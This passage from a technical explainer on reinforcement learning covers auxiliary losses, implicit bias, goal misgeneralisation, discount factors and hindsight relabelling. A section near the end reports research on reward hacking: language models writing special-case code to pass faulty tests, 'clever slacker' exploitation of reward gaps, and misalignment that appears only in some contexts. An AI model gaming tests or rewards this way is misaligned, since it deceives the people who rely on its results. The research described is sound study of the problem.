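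The details of the cropping also mattered. Starting from an image 88 pixels wide instead of 100 raised the score on cheetah run, a running task, from 172 to 354. None of the 19 losses raised it above 302 with the default crop. But the smaller image lowered the score on a walking task from 422 to 192.

### Doubling the training time

For some methods, Li and colleagues also doubled training to 200,000 steps. On three of the tasks, the scores were:

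| Task | Steps | Cropping only | With CURL's loss | With DINO's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball in cup | 100,000 | 541 | 730 | 917 |
| Ball in cup | 200,000 | 945 | 935 | 953 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 100,000 | 563 | 472 | 686 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 200,000 | 851 | 776 | 858 |
| Cheetah run | 100,000 | 172 | 215 | 198 |
| Cheetah run | 200,000 | 424 | 308 | 249 |

On ball in cup, DINO's lead of 376 points shrank to 8. Its lead on cartpole also almost disappeared. On both tasks, the auxiliary loss helped the agent reach a good score sooner, but there is little sign that it produced a better final policy.

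On cheetah run, both auxiliary losses gave a small advantage at 100,000 steps and a clear disadvantage at 200,000. This resembles the reversal with image reconstruction in Labyrinth. However, all the scores were still rising fast, so longer training could change the order again.

The ranking of methods also depended on the environment, and no loss was best in every one. In seven Atari games, with 20 runs per game, Li and colleagues found that cropping made the basic learner worse overall, while adding a reconstruction loss gave the best overall result. On the control tasks, reconstruction had done slightly worse than cropping alone. With a real robot arm that had to reach for a cube, SAC learned no effective policy from uncropped images, and cropping alone beat both CURL and a tuned combination of auxiliary losses.

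### Searching for a better loss

In most of this research, people design the auxiliary losses by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) describes a program that searches for them automatically. Each of the about 7.5 × 10²⁰ possible losses trains the agent to predict some of the states, actions and rewards in a short sequence from others in the same sequence. The program trained an agent with each of 100 candidates, kept the best quarter, altered those to make new candidates, and repeated this.

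The winning loss uses the features of one state and the next three actions to predict the features of two later states and two rewards. One of those rewards comes from the step before the given state, a target that a human designer would be unlikely to choose.

The researchers then trained ten agents per task with the winning loss and compared them with CURL's published results. Averaged over the six control tasks, the scores were:

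| Steps | Winning loss | CURL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 714 | 560 |
| 500,000 | 881 | 846 |

The lead fell from 154 points to 35, so most of the early advantage came from faster learning. On several tasks, both methods were close to the maximum by 500,000 steps and had little room to differ. On cheetah run, where both were still well short of the maximum, the winning loss led by 95 points. That lead could persist in the final policies, or it could disappear with more training.

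The search ranked candidates by their average score at five points in training, from 100,000 to 500,000 steps, so it did not separate learning speed from final quality. For example, a run with scores of 400, 600, 700, 700 and 700 averages 620 and would rank above one with scores of 200, 500, 700, 800 and 850, which averages 610, even though the second run ends with the better policy and is still improving. The search also trained each candidate only once per environment.

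The researchers then compared candidates with and without a given kind of prediction. One kind was state reconstruction, in which the network predicts a state's features from the same state. The next table shows the difference in average score between candidates with and without it.

| Task | Input | Difference with state reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah run | images | +42 |
| Reacher | images | +71 |
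| Walker | images | +14 (not statistically significant) |
| Cheetah run | measurements | −50 |
| Hopper | measurements | −26 |
| Quadruped run | measurements | −82 |

The measurements are quantities such as positions and speeds, which the agent receives as a list of numbers. The researchers attribute the difference to random cropping. With images, reconstruction combined with cropping forces the network to extract features that survive the crop. The measurements were not cropped, so the network could reconstruct them without learning anything useful.

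These differences compare auxiliary losses with one another, so a negative number does not mean that reconstruction was worse than having no auxiliary loss. The program also derived new losses from successful old ones rather than sampling them at random, so a kind of prediction may look good because it often appeared alongside another that helped.

The winning loss also helped agents that received measurements, beating all the baselines on 12 of 18 tasks. A second search, run on measurements, found a loss that beat them on 16. The largest gains were on tasks with a simulated humanoid. After a million steps, agents using the first winning loss scored 299 out of 1,000 at walking, while SAC had learned almost nothing and scored 2. These agents clearly had different policies, but 299 is too low to show what either method would eventually achieve.

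### Stopped gradients and random targets

An auxiliary loss might help the network find the features it would have learned anyway, or it might lead to different ones. Comparing scores cannot show which of these happened, but blocking particular gradients gives some information.

Srinivas and colleagues blocked the critic's gradient before it reached CURL's image-processing layers, so only the contrastive loss, which doesn't use reward, trained them. On most tasks, the agent still learned a near-optimal policy from the resulting features. It did much worse on cheetah run, so the features lacked something that task needed.

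The reward still influenced this experiment indirectly, through the policy that collected the images. The result shows only that ordinary training wasn't necessary for good features, not that it would have produced different ones.

The auxiliary targets do not have to be meaningful. Echchahed and Castro describe 2021 work by Zheng and colleagues in which the network predicted random features of future observations. This improved the representation even when a stop-gradient kept the main task from training it. Varied targets can apparently help without being chosen for their connection to the reward, as in Lyle and Rowland's model with random reward functions.

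### Agents that fail without the extra loss

The average score can also hide two very different outcomes. *Work in Progress* (Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal, 2020) trained agents in three scenarios of VizDoom, another first-person game, with ten runs per setting. The auxiliary task was to reconstruct the current image or to predict a discounted sum of the current and future images.

The basic agent learned well when it collected 128 steps of experience from each copy of the game before every update, but it failed with only eight. Adding the auxiliary loss restored its performance and sometimes raised it above that of the original agent. A shorter sequence also means less data per update, but using more copies of the game to make up the difference did not make the basic agent learn well, so the smaller batch alone did not explain the failure.

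With 32 steps and no auxiliary loss, six of the ten runs in one scenario stopped improving early and never recovered, while the other four kept learning. The average curve therefore matched neither group. If an auxiliary loss reduces the number of failed runs, the average rises even if the successful runs are no faster or better. Preventing a run from failing does much more than speed it up, because failed runs generally stayed at the same level and longer training would probably not have helped them.

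The original hypothesis was that predicting further ahead would help more. Long-range prediction beat plain reconstruction in two scenarios, but there was no consistent trend.

More recent work has not found a dependable rule for when such losses help. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, which reported mixed results, conjectures that the extra task keeps information in the critic when the reward provides little. This would fit the failed runs in VizDoom, but the paper advises testing the loss on each new problem.

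### The weight of the loss

In the gamble with one shared feature, a change of units could determine which feature the network learned. Li and colleagues ran into the same problem. One of their auxiliary tasks was to predict both the next reward, which is a single number, and the next state's features, which are many numbers. Their first version averaged the error over all these numbers, so the reward had almost no weight. On cheetah run, the results were:

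| Auxiliary task | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Predict the reward | 279 |
| Predict the next features | 0.7 |
| Predict both, averaged over all numbers | 12 |
| Predict both, with equal weight for each part | 216 |

The agent with no auxiliary loss scored 172. Adding the same two predictions therefore made the policy either much worse or better, depending on how the programmer averaged the errors.

An auxiliary-loss weight that works in one environment may not work in another. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal found that the best weight for long-range prediction was 100 in two scenarios and 500 in the third. Jaderberg and colleagues used much smaller weights for pixel control on Atari than in Labyrinth, because pixel changes differ in size from game to game.

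Another option is to use the auxiliary loss first and then turn it off. Li and colleagues trained the image-processing layers on reconstruction alone, using 100,000 steps of recorded data, and then trained the agent for another 100,000 steps without the auxiliary loss. This scored higher than 200,000 steps of joint training on ball in cup (915 versus 579) and cartpole (759 versus 467), but lower on the walking task (308 versus 700). For the other losses, joint training usually did better with the same amount of data. In the two-stage runs, another agent had collected the first half of the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of turning the loss off.

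### Measuring the features

Li and colleagues also measured the features directly, using four measures on the cartpole task with five runs per method. One measure, orthogonality, is how different the feature vectors of different states are. It would be zero if the network gave every state the same features, which is the collapse that self-prediction has to avoid. Its correlation with the agent's score was 0.44. The measure most strongly correlated with the score, at −0.63, was the error of a separate network that predicted the true state from the features. Agents tended to score higher when their features contained more information about the state.

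These correlations do not show that better features caused the higher scores. Features and scores both change during training, which could by itself produce a correlation. Most methods also ended up with similar values on three of the measures, despite large differences in their scores.

Some of the poor results look like collapse. SimSiam, a loss that makes the features of two crops of an image match, averaged only 44 on the six control tasks, well below SAC with no cropping at all. Collapsed features would satisfy this loss. But DINO also matches pairs of crops without pushing the features of different images apart, and it did well. The scores alone cannot show whether SimSiam's features collapsed or training failed for another reason.

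### Load balancing in language models

Large language models often use auxiliary losses to spread work evenly across parts of the network. In a mixture-of-experts network, each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If the router sends most tokens to the same few experts, the others learn little and the hardware that runs them sits idle. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss, which is lowest when all experts get the same number of tokens.

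The load-balancing loss can conflict with the main loss. Suppose the training text is 70% prose and 30% code, and a layer with two experts predicts text best when one handles all the prose and the other all the code. The load-balancing loss still pushes the router to send some prose to the code expert. Its gradient also reaches earlier layers, because the router's input depends on them. If the weight on this loss is too small, the load stays uneven, and if it is too large, the model's predictions get worse.

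Some developers have replaced the load-balancing loss with a rule that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024. Each expert has an adjustable number, called a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After each batch, the software raises the bias of experts that received too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that received too many. The bias has no gradient, so balancing no longer directly changes the network's weights.

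The rule still changes what the model learns. Suppose a token scores 0.60 for the first expert and 0.55 for the second. Without a bias, the first expert processes the token and learns from it. If the second expert has a bias of 0.10, the token goes there instead. In the example with prose and code, an even load requires sending some prose to the code expert with either method. A fair test of the two methods therefore has to compare models with equally balanced loads. Otherwise, a difference in prediction quality may only reflect how strictly each method enforced the balance.

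## Which of several optimal policies training selects

When several policies tie for the best score, the reward can't determine which one training will return. That depends on the starting point, the optimiser, the data and how the model encodes its functions. An auxiliary loss can also influence it.

### Two weights and one data point

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to fit a single data point, with input (1, 1) and target 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit it perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to its input. Both inputs are 1, so weights that start at zero stay equal, and training ends at (0.5, 0.5).

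Suppose a programmer writes the same model as v₁x₁ + 3v₂x₂. Its effective weights are v₁ and 3v₂, so it can represent the same functions and has the same perfect fits. But the gradient for v₂ is three times as large as the gradient for v₁, and each change in v₂ changes the second effective weight by three times as much. The second effective weight therefore grows nine times as fast as the first, and training ends at effective weights of (0.1, 0.9).

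Both models predict 1 at the training point. At (1, 0), the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0.1. If an agent used this prediction to decide whether to pay 0.3 for a gamble, it would accept with the first model and decline with the second.

The starting point also matters. If the original model starts at (0.4, 0), its prediction is too low by 0.6. Training adds 0.3 to each weight and ends at (0.7, 0.3).

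### Implicit bias

An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to settle on particular solutions among equally good ones. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe this bias exactly for linear models in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. They assume that some choice of weights fits all the data, that the loss has a single finite minimum for each prediction, as the squared error does, and that training brings the loss to zero. Gradient descent then ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point, because every gradient is a combination of the training inputs and the weights can change only by such combinations. The step size does not affect which solution it reaches, and neither does standard momentum if the weights start at zero.

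The same theorem holds, with other measures of distance, for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes gradient descent. This covers the rescaled model, where training from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest value of w₁² + w₂²/9. Changes to the second weight count a ninth as much as changes to the first, so the second weight accounts for most of the fit.

With some optimisers, even the step size affects which solution training finds. In one of the paper's examples, the input is (1, 2), the target is 1, and both weights start at 1. The optimiser is a form of natural gradient descent that multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight itself. With infinitely small steps, training ends at (0.5, 0.25). With a step size of 0.1, the first step reaches (0.6, 0.2), which also fits the target exactly, so training stops there.

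Classification works differently, because the usual logistic loss has no minimum at finite weights when the model can separate the classes perfectly. The weights keep growing, and only their direction affects the predicted class. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest training example. Their theorem covers linear models trained with a small enough fixed step size on a smooth, decreasing loss whose slope shrinks exponentially. As the weights grow, examples far from the boundary contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the nearest ones determine the direction.

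The starting point makes no difference in the limit, but training approaches that limit slowly. For almost all datasets, the distance to the final direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. At that rate, halving the distance that remains after a million steps takes a trillion steps. Soudry and colleagues add that a different optimiser, such as Adam, changes the bias.

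The maximum margin also depends on scale. Suppose the only training example is (1, 1), with a positive label. Training gives the original two-weight model weights in the direction (1, 1), and the rescaled model effective weights in the direction (1, 9). For the new input (1, −0.5), the original model gives a positive answer and the rescaled model a negative one.

Less is known about deep networks. According to the review in *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026), training can select different solutions in convolutional and fully connected linear networks even though they represent the same functions, and results for some deeper networks need further assumptions about the networks' structure. None of these theorems covers an agent that collects its own data.

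### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The 70 shortest routes through the earlier grid earn the same reward wherever the agent follows them. Other policies earn equal reward only in the situations that training includes, and one of them can fail badly in other situations.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

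The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal.

The number of training levels did not prevent this, because none of them separated the two goals. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also learned to pursue the coin when it continued training, without reward information, on levels with randomly placed coins.

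More data can break a tie because two goals that earn the same reward on one set of levels may earn different rewards on another. For example, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end agree only as long as the coin is at the end. Potential-based shaping is different because its guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same holds in every environment.

Langosco and colleagues also tested the CoinRun agent's critic on 950 images. Its value estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward.

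In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. In the test, the agent had to choose between a red line, which had the familiar shape, and a yellow gem, which had the familiar colour. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Following colour and following shape earned the same reward in training, so the preference must come from the network or the training process.

Some of their results involve more than ties between optimal policies. In a third experiment, the agent learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a larger region around that corner, going to the corner was no longer optimal, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Training fell short of the optimum here, as it did in the earlier bandit experiments.

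The word "goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the network explicitly represents a goal. Langosco and colleagues formally test whether the agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed set of reactions to its surroundings. On paths they had constructed in a grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading directly to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random.

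### Equally good answers in language models

Ties are common in language models because many different responses can earn the same score. For example, a model might be able to give two correct answers, A and B, each with a reward of 1, or a wrong answer with a reward of 0. It starts by giving A 20% of the time, B 10% and the wrong answer 70%. The table shows the policy each of four methods has reached when the probability of the wrong answer falls to 1%, assuming exact gradients and very small steps.

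| Method | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 92.5% | 6.5% |
| Natural policy gradient | 66% | 33% |
| Optimum with a KL penalty for leaving the starting model | 66% | 33% |
| Optimum with an entropy bonus | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The ordinary gradient changes each answer's parameter in proportion to that answer's current probability, so A's early lead grows. The natural gradient removes this effect and keeps the original two-to-one ratio, as does the KL penalty. An entropy bonus makes equally good answers equally likely. All four policies have the same expected reward, 0.99, but a user would see quite different behaviour.

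*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the optimal policy changes when the reward changes slightly. The optimal Q-values change continuously, by at most the largest change in the reward divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, changing rewards by at most 0.001 changes each optimal Q-value by at most 0.1. An action whose Q-value exceeds all others by more than 0.2 therefore stays optimal. But if two actions are tied for best, the same small change can make either of them the only optimal action, so the optimal policy can change abruptly.

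Xu uses ties between optimal policies to explain several problems with language models. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that reasons soundly earns the same reward as one that guesses correctly and then makes up a justification. A model that ignores the requested length or format loses nothing if the reward doesn't depend on them. Xu calls a model that exploits such gaps a "clever slacker". A small bonus for correct formatting, or a small penalty for long answers, can break the tie in favour of the behaviour the designer wants.

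Xu also proves that an entropy bonus removes the jump, though it also makes the policy more random. Suppose two answers are tied and the weight on the entropy bonus is 0.1. Adding 0.001 to the reward for one of them raises its probability from 50% to only 50.25%. But an answer whose reward is 0.1 lower than the other's still gets a probability of 27%.

These results concern the optimal policy, but a training run may respond very differently to a small bonus. In the table's example, adding 0.001 to the reward for B makes always giving B the only optimal policy. With the natural policy gradient, training takes about 250 times as long to reverse the two-to-one ratio in favour of A as it does to reduce the probability of the wrong answer to 1%, so a run that stops at 1% still prefers A.

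Normalisation can amplify a small difference in reward between two correct answers. If a GRPO group contains one A and one B, with rewards of 1 and 1.001, dividing by the standard deviation makes this gap count as much as the gap between a wrong and a right answer. A bonus that would barely matter without normalisation can then determine which correct answer the model learns to give.

### The same scoring with different prompts

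Recent experiments on reward hacking changed what a language model learned without changing how the researchers scored its outputs. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in a task or its scoring instead of doing what the designer intended.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special exception for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. The procedure had three steps:

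- They told the model to pass the tests even if that required special exceptions. It hacked 28% of the time.
- They sampled ten responses per problem and kept only honest solutions. A language model judged the code, and the researchers also checked samples by hand, which caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed.
- They trained the model on the remaining 146 responses, with the instruction to pass the tests removed from the prompt.

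Every solution in the training data was honest, yet the trained model hacked more often than the original model on new problems of the same type. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompt, training on the same solutions made the model hack less.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. In the training data, 50% of responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. Training taught the model to reason this way even without the instruction, and a model that thinks more about passing the tests may sometimes cheat.

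Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which one model's outputs pass on a trait to another model through patterns with no obvious connection to the trait. This effect should be weak when the two models are different, so Azarbal and colleagues used the same data to train other OpenAI models. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. But in every case, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation.

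The experiment used supervised training on selected responses rather than full reinforcement learning, and it covered only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Readers of the post suggested training on the code without the reasoning, which would test the main explanation directly. One reader on the Alignment Forum also disputed that the training and test conditions were the same, because the researchers had filtered hacks out of the training responses but not the test responses. Still, the experiment shows that correct scores on every training example are not enough to determine what a model learns. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

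Changing the prompt can also help. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that generates responses with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model as if the prompts had permitted it. The model learns to behave well even when it has permission not to. This reduced several problems, including flattery and code with special cases for incorrect tests, without correcting the flawed training signal. A possible drawback, raised by a reader in a discussion of the work, is that in a GRPO experiment the method lowered both the training reward and the true reward compared with standard training. The researchers replied that the training reward still rose more than it did with a penalty strong enough to prevent the misbehaviour.

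Studies have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many other situations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards could have the same effect, but that a change to the training prompt could prevent it. When the prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack but did not misbehave more widely. One plausible explanation is that a model with permission to hack is following instructions, so it does not learn to ignore what its developers want.

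*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour instead of removing it, so it appears only in certain contexts. A model trained with an inoculation prompt might behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembles its training prompts, so tests need to include such prompts.

### Does the reward define the agent's goal?

Alex Turner, who worked on the reward-hacking experiment, had argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is better understood as a tool that shapes the network. When an action leads to a high reward, the update strengthens whatever computations produced the action. The resulting agent may care about the task, about something associated with it, or about nothing in particular. Turner argued that people often mistakenly assume that a trained agent will want reward, or that the reward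 function describes its goals.

The earlier bandit example fits this view. Rewards of 2 and 1 describe the same goal as rewards of 1 and 0, but only the first pair could leave the natural-gradient learner stuck on the worse arm.

Turner later specified that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which don't plan with a model of the environment. This limits the claim considerably, because an agent that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward optimises reward in a plain sense while it acts. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern, a writer on AI, considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

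Other critics distinguish the aim of training from the aim of the trained agent. Training searches for policies with high reward, even if the resulting policy never considers reward. This is compatible with Turner's claim but limits its implications. If training found a policy that was optimal in every situation, and there was only one such policy, the reward would fully determine the agent's behaviour, whatever computations produced it. How the reward shapes the network matters most when training doesn't reach an optimal policy or when several policies are optimal.

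Turner described the 2025 experiment as a success for this view, because training had strengthened the reasoning behind the honest solutions as well as the solutions themselves. One commenter on the post replied that the experiment supports only the weaker claim that training on a written line of reasoning makes the model use that reasoning more often. Turner's broader claim is about the computations inside the network. An update changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes the same text more likely, and this need not strengthen the computation that produced the text. Another commenter objected that researchers had discussed models earning high rewards for the wrong reasons well before 2022.

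People also cite reward hacking in current language models as evidence against Turner. Turner replies that a model which writes special exceptions for a test is exploiting a badly specified task, which doesn't show that it wants the reward itself. Readers discussing this reply doubted that exploiting a task and wanting reward are always easy to tell apart. Turner has also become less confident than in 2022, because language models now learn about reward from their training text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen an existing tendency to seek it.

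The essay's definition of a "reward optimizer" suggests testing whether an agent reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Ordinary training rarely offers that choice, because the reward usually comes from completing the task. Asking a language model to explain its actions may not settle the matter either. If it writes that an action will earn more reward, it may be aiming for reward, or it may be using "reward" to mean doing the task well.

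## Changes that move the optimum and still improve the learned policy

Some common training techniques change which policy is optimal but produce agents that score higher on the original task. Three examples are planning with a smaller discount factor, rewarding the agent for acting randomly, and scoring failed attempts as if their outcome had been the goal.

### A smaller discount factor

A task's discount factor determines how good each policy is, but the program that computes the policy can use a smaller one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, call the first the evaluation discount and the second the guidance discount.

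Suppose action a gives an immediate reward of 1 and action b gives none. Either action can then lead to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or a bad state, which gives none. With a discount of 0.99, the good state is worth 100, so b is better if its probability of leading there is at least about 1 percentage point higher than a's. With a discount of 0.9, the good state is worth 10 and the threshold is about 11 points. If the true difference is 5 points and the evaluation discount is 0.99, an agent that plans with 0.9 picks the wrong action however much data it has.

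Now suppose both actions lead to the good state half the time, so a is better by 1 at either discount. The agent has to estimate these chances from 20 tries of each action. It wrongly picks b 44% of the time with a discount of 0.99, but only 21% with 0.9. The smaller discount gives less weight to future rewards, so errors in the estimated chances affect the choice less.

Jiang and colleagues proved a bound that contains both effects. Their planner knows the rewards, estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of every action in every state, and then plans as if the estimates were correct. Let γ_e be the evaluation discount, γ the guidance discount and R_max the largest reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's policy loses at most

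R_max (γ_e − γ) / [(1 − γ_e)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n]

from any starting state. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition probabilities. The first term is the bias from planning with the wrong discount, and the second is the error from limited data. With γ_e = 0.99 and R_max = 1, they change as follows:

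| Guidance discount | Bias term | Multiplier on the square root |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 98 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 20,000 |

The number of candidate policies also grows with the discount. At a discount of zero, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, if there are no ties. In a task with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies are candidates when the discount is large enough, unless every state offers the same best reward. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model with too many options fits the noise in its data.

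The bound explains the direction of the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing a discount. No policy can lose more than 100 in this example. With 10 states, 2 actions, all policies as candidates and δ = 0.05, the error term at a discount of 0.99 falls below 100 only after about 270,000 samples per state-action pair.

In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99, and estimated each from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten steps. The best guidance discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Choosing the discount by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from planning, came close to the best fixed choice at every data size.

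### Why a smaller discount helps a learner

In temporal-difference learning, a smaller discount acts like a penalty on large value estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved this by rewriting the update. Multiplying the TD error at discount γ by γ_e/γ gives

(γ_e/γ)r + γ_e V(s') − V(s) − [(γ_e − γ)/γ] V(s).

The first three terms are an ordinary TD error at discount γ_e with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, as a penalty on its square would. With γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the rewards are multiplied by 1.1 and the pull is 0.1 V(s). Dividing the learning rate by 1.1 then makes the two learners' updates identical, even when V is a neural network.

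Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots with TD3, an actor-critic method, running each setting 20 times and judging the final policies by their undiscounted reward. Discounts of about 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower ones were generally better with less experience. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that TD3 failed on a task of limited length when the discount exceeded 0.99. The proposed remedy is to keep the short horizon and learn a different reward for it, which raised the average score at a discount of 0.99 from about 3,200 to 3,400.

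The smaller discount is a crude correction, though. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that it gives the same optimal policy as keeping the true discount and blending every transition with one fixed distribution over next states. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 amounts to assuming that 9% of moves lead to a random state that doesn't depend on the action. This has the same effect as adding 10 imaginary observations to an action with 100 real ones, but only 1 to an action with 10. The correction is therefore strongest where the agent has the most data and needs correcting least. Rathnam and colleagues got better results by adding the same number of imaginary observations everywhere, and *AdaGamma* (2026) instead lets the discount depend on the state.

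Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the same blend as caution, because planning with a smaller discount is equivalent to preparing for the worst possible distribution. They trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, from a fixed log of 50 trajectories by a moderately good policy, plus a varying number of fragments from a random one. The learning method, BCQ, avoids actions that the log does not support. Its scores, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, were:

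| Random fragments added | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 52.8 | 40.3 |
| 10 | 47.9 | 41.0 |
| 50 | 12.7 | 44.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 41.6 |

The smaller discount lowered the score by 12.5 points with clean data, but with the most random data it turned near-total failure into a usable policy. These averages cover only three runs, and the benefit depends on the task: on a running robot, the same method raised the score by only about 1 point with 100 random fragments. Hu and colleagues found that the best discount rises as the dataset grows.

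### Entropy bonuses

The entropy of a policy measures how random its choices are. With two actions, it is zero if the policy always takes the same one and about 0.69 if both are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds τ times the entropy to the reward at each step. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that researchers have used such bonuses to prove exponentially fast convergence, but that the policy that is optimal with the bonus may not be optimal for the original reward.

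Moving to the new optimum lowers the score by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ), the largest possible bonus. The new optimum maximizes score plus bonus, so its total is at least as high as that of the original optimal policy, whose bonus can't be negative. The score can therefore fall by no more than the new policy's bonus. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the limit is about 1.4.

An entropy bonus can move the optimum but also make it easier to reach. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) found that the shape of the objective can make policy optimisation difficult even with exact gradients. In some environments, more random policies smoothed the objective, connected separate peaks and allowed larger learning rates.

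A small example shows how a peak can disappear. An agent chooses between A and B twice, picking B with the same probability p each time. The score is 1 for choosing A twice, 2 for choosing B twice, and 0 for choosing one of each, so the expected score is (1 − p)² + 2p². Below p = 1/3, raising p lowers the expected score. An agent that starts at p = 0.2 and follows the exact gradient therefore ends up always choosing A, with a score of 1.

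With τ = 0.4, the gradient points towards B at every p below 0.993, so training settles at p = 0.993 with a score of 1.97. This is slightly below the true optimum of 2 and nearly twice the score that the unmodified objective produced. Removing the bonus then lets the agent move the rest of the way to the optimum. The result depends on the weight τ. With τ = 0.1, the agent that starts at 0.2 still gets stuck choosing mostly A, and with τ = 2 it ends at p = 0.6 with a score of 0.88, which is worse than with no bonus.

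### Hindsight relabelling

Some agents receive a goal as part of their input, such as a position to which a robot should push a box. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, an untrained agent may never receive any reward. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed storing each attempt several times, once with its original goal and again with goals the agent did reach, so that a push that sent the box to the wrong place becomes an example of how to send it there.

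One test was a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit per step to match a target pattern. DQN alone solved it for up to 13 bits, and DQN with relabelling for up to 50. On three simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing an object), the basic learner solved none without relabelling and all three with it. Neither version succeeded on these tasks when rewards were based on the distance between the object and the goal.

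Relabelling leaves the reward function for every goal unchanged, but it selects goals after seeing the outcome. This does no harm if actions have predictable results, but if luck plays a part, the data for a goal contain too many lucky successes.

Suppose an agent has two ways to reach goal G. The safe route always works and takes three steps. The risky action reaches G in one step half the time and otherwise drops the agent into a pit, which ends the episode. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.81 and the risky action 0.5.

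The agent tries the risky action 100 times with G as its goal, and the software adds four relabelled copies of each attempt. The 50 failures get copies with the pit as their goal, which give no information about G. The 50 successes get 200 copies with G as their goal. The data for G then contain 250 successes and 50 failures, so the learner values the risky action at 250/300 = 0.83 and prefers it to the safe route. More data with the same mix would not correct this. The agent chooses wrongly whenever the risky action's true success rate is between about 46% and 81%.

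In this example, weighting each success by one fifth restores the correct estimate of 0.5. *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) identifies a bias from hindsight experience and counters it by scaling hindsight rewards relative to real ones. *USHER* (Schramm and colleagues, 2022) develops an importance-sampling correction for random environments.

### Should the optimum stay the same?

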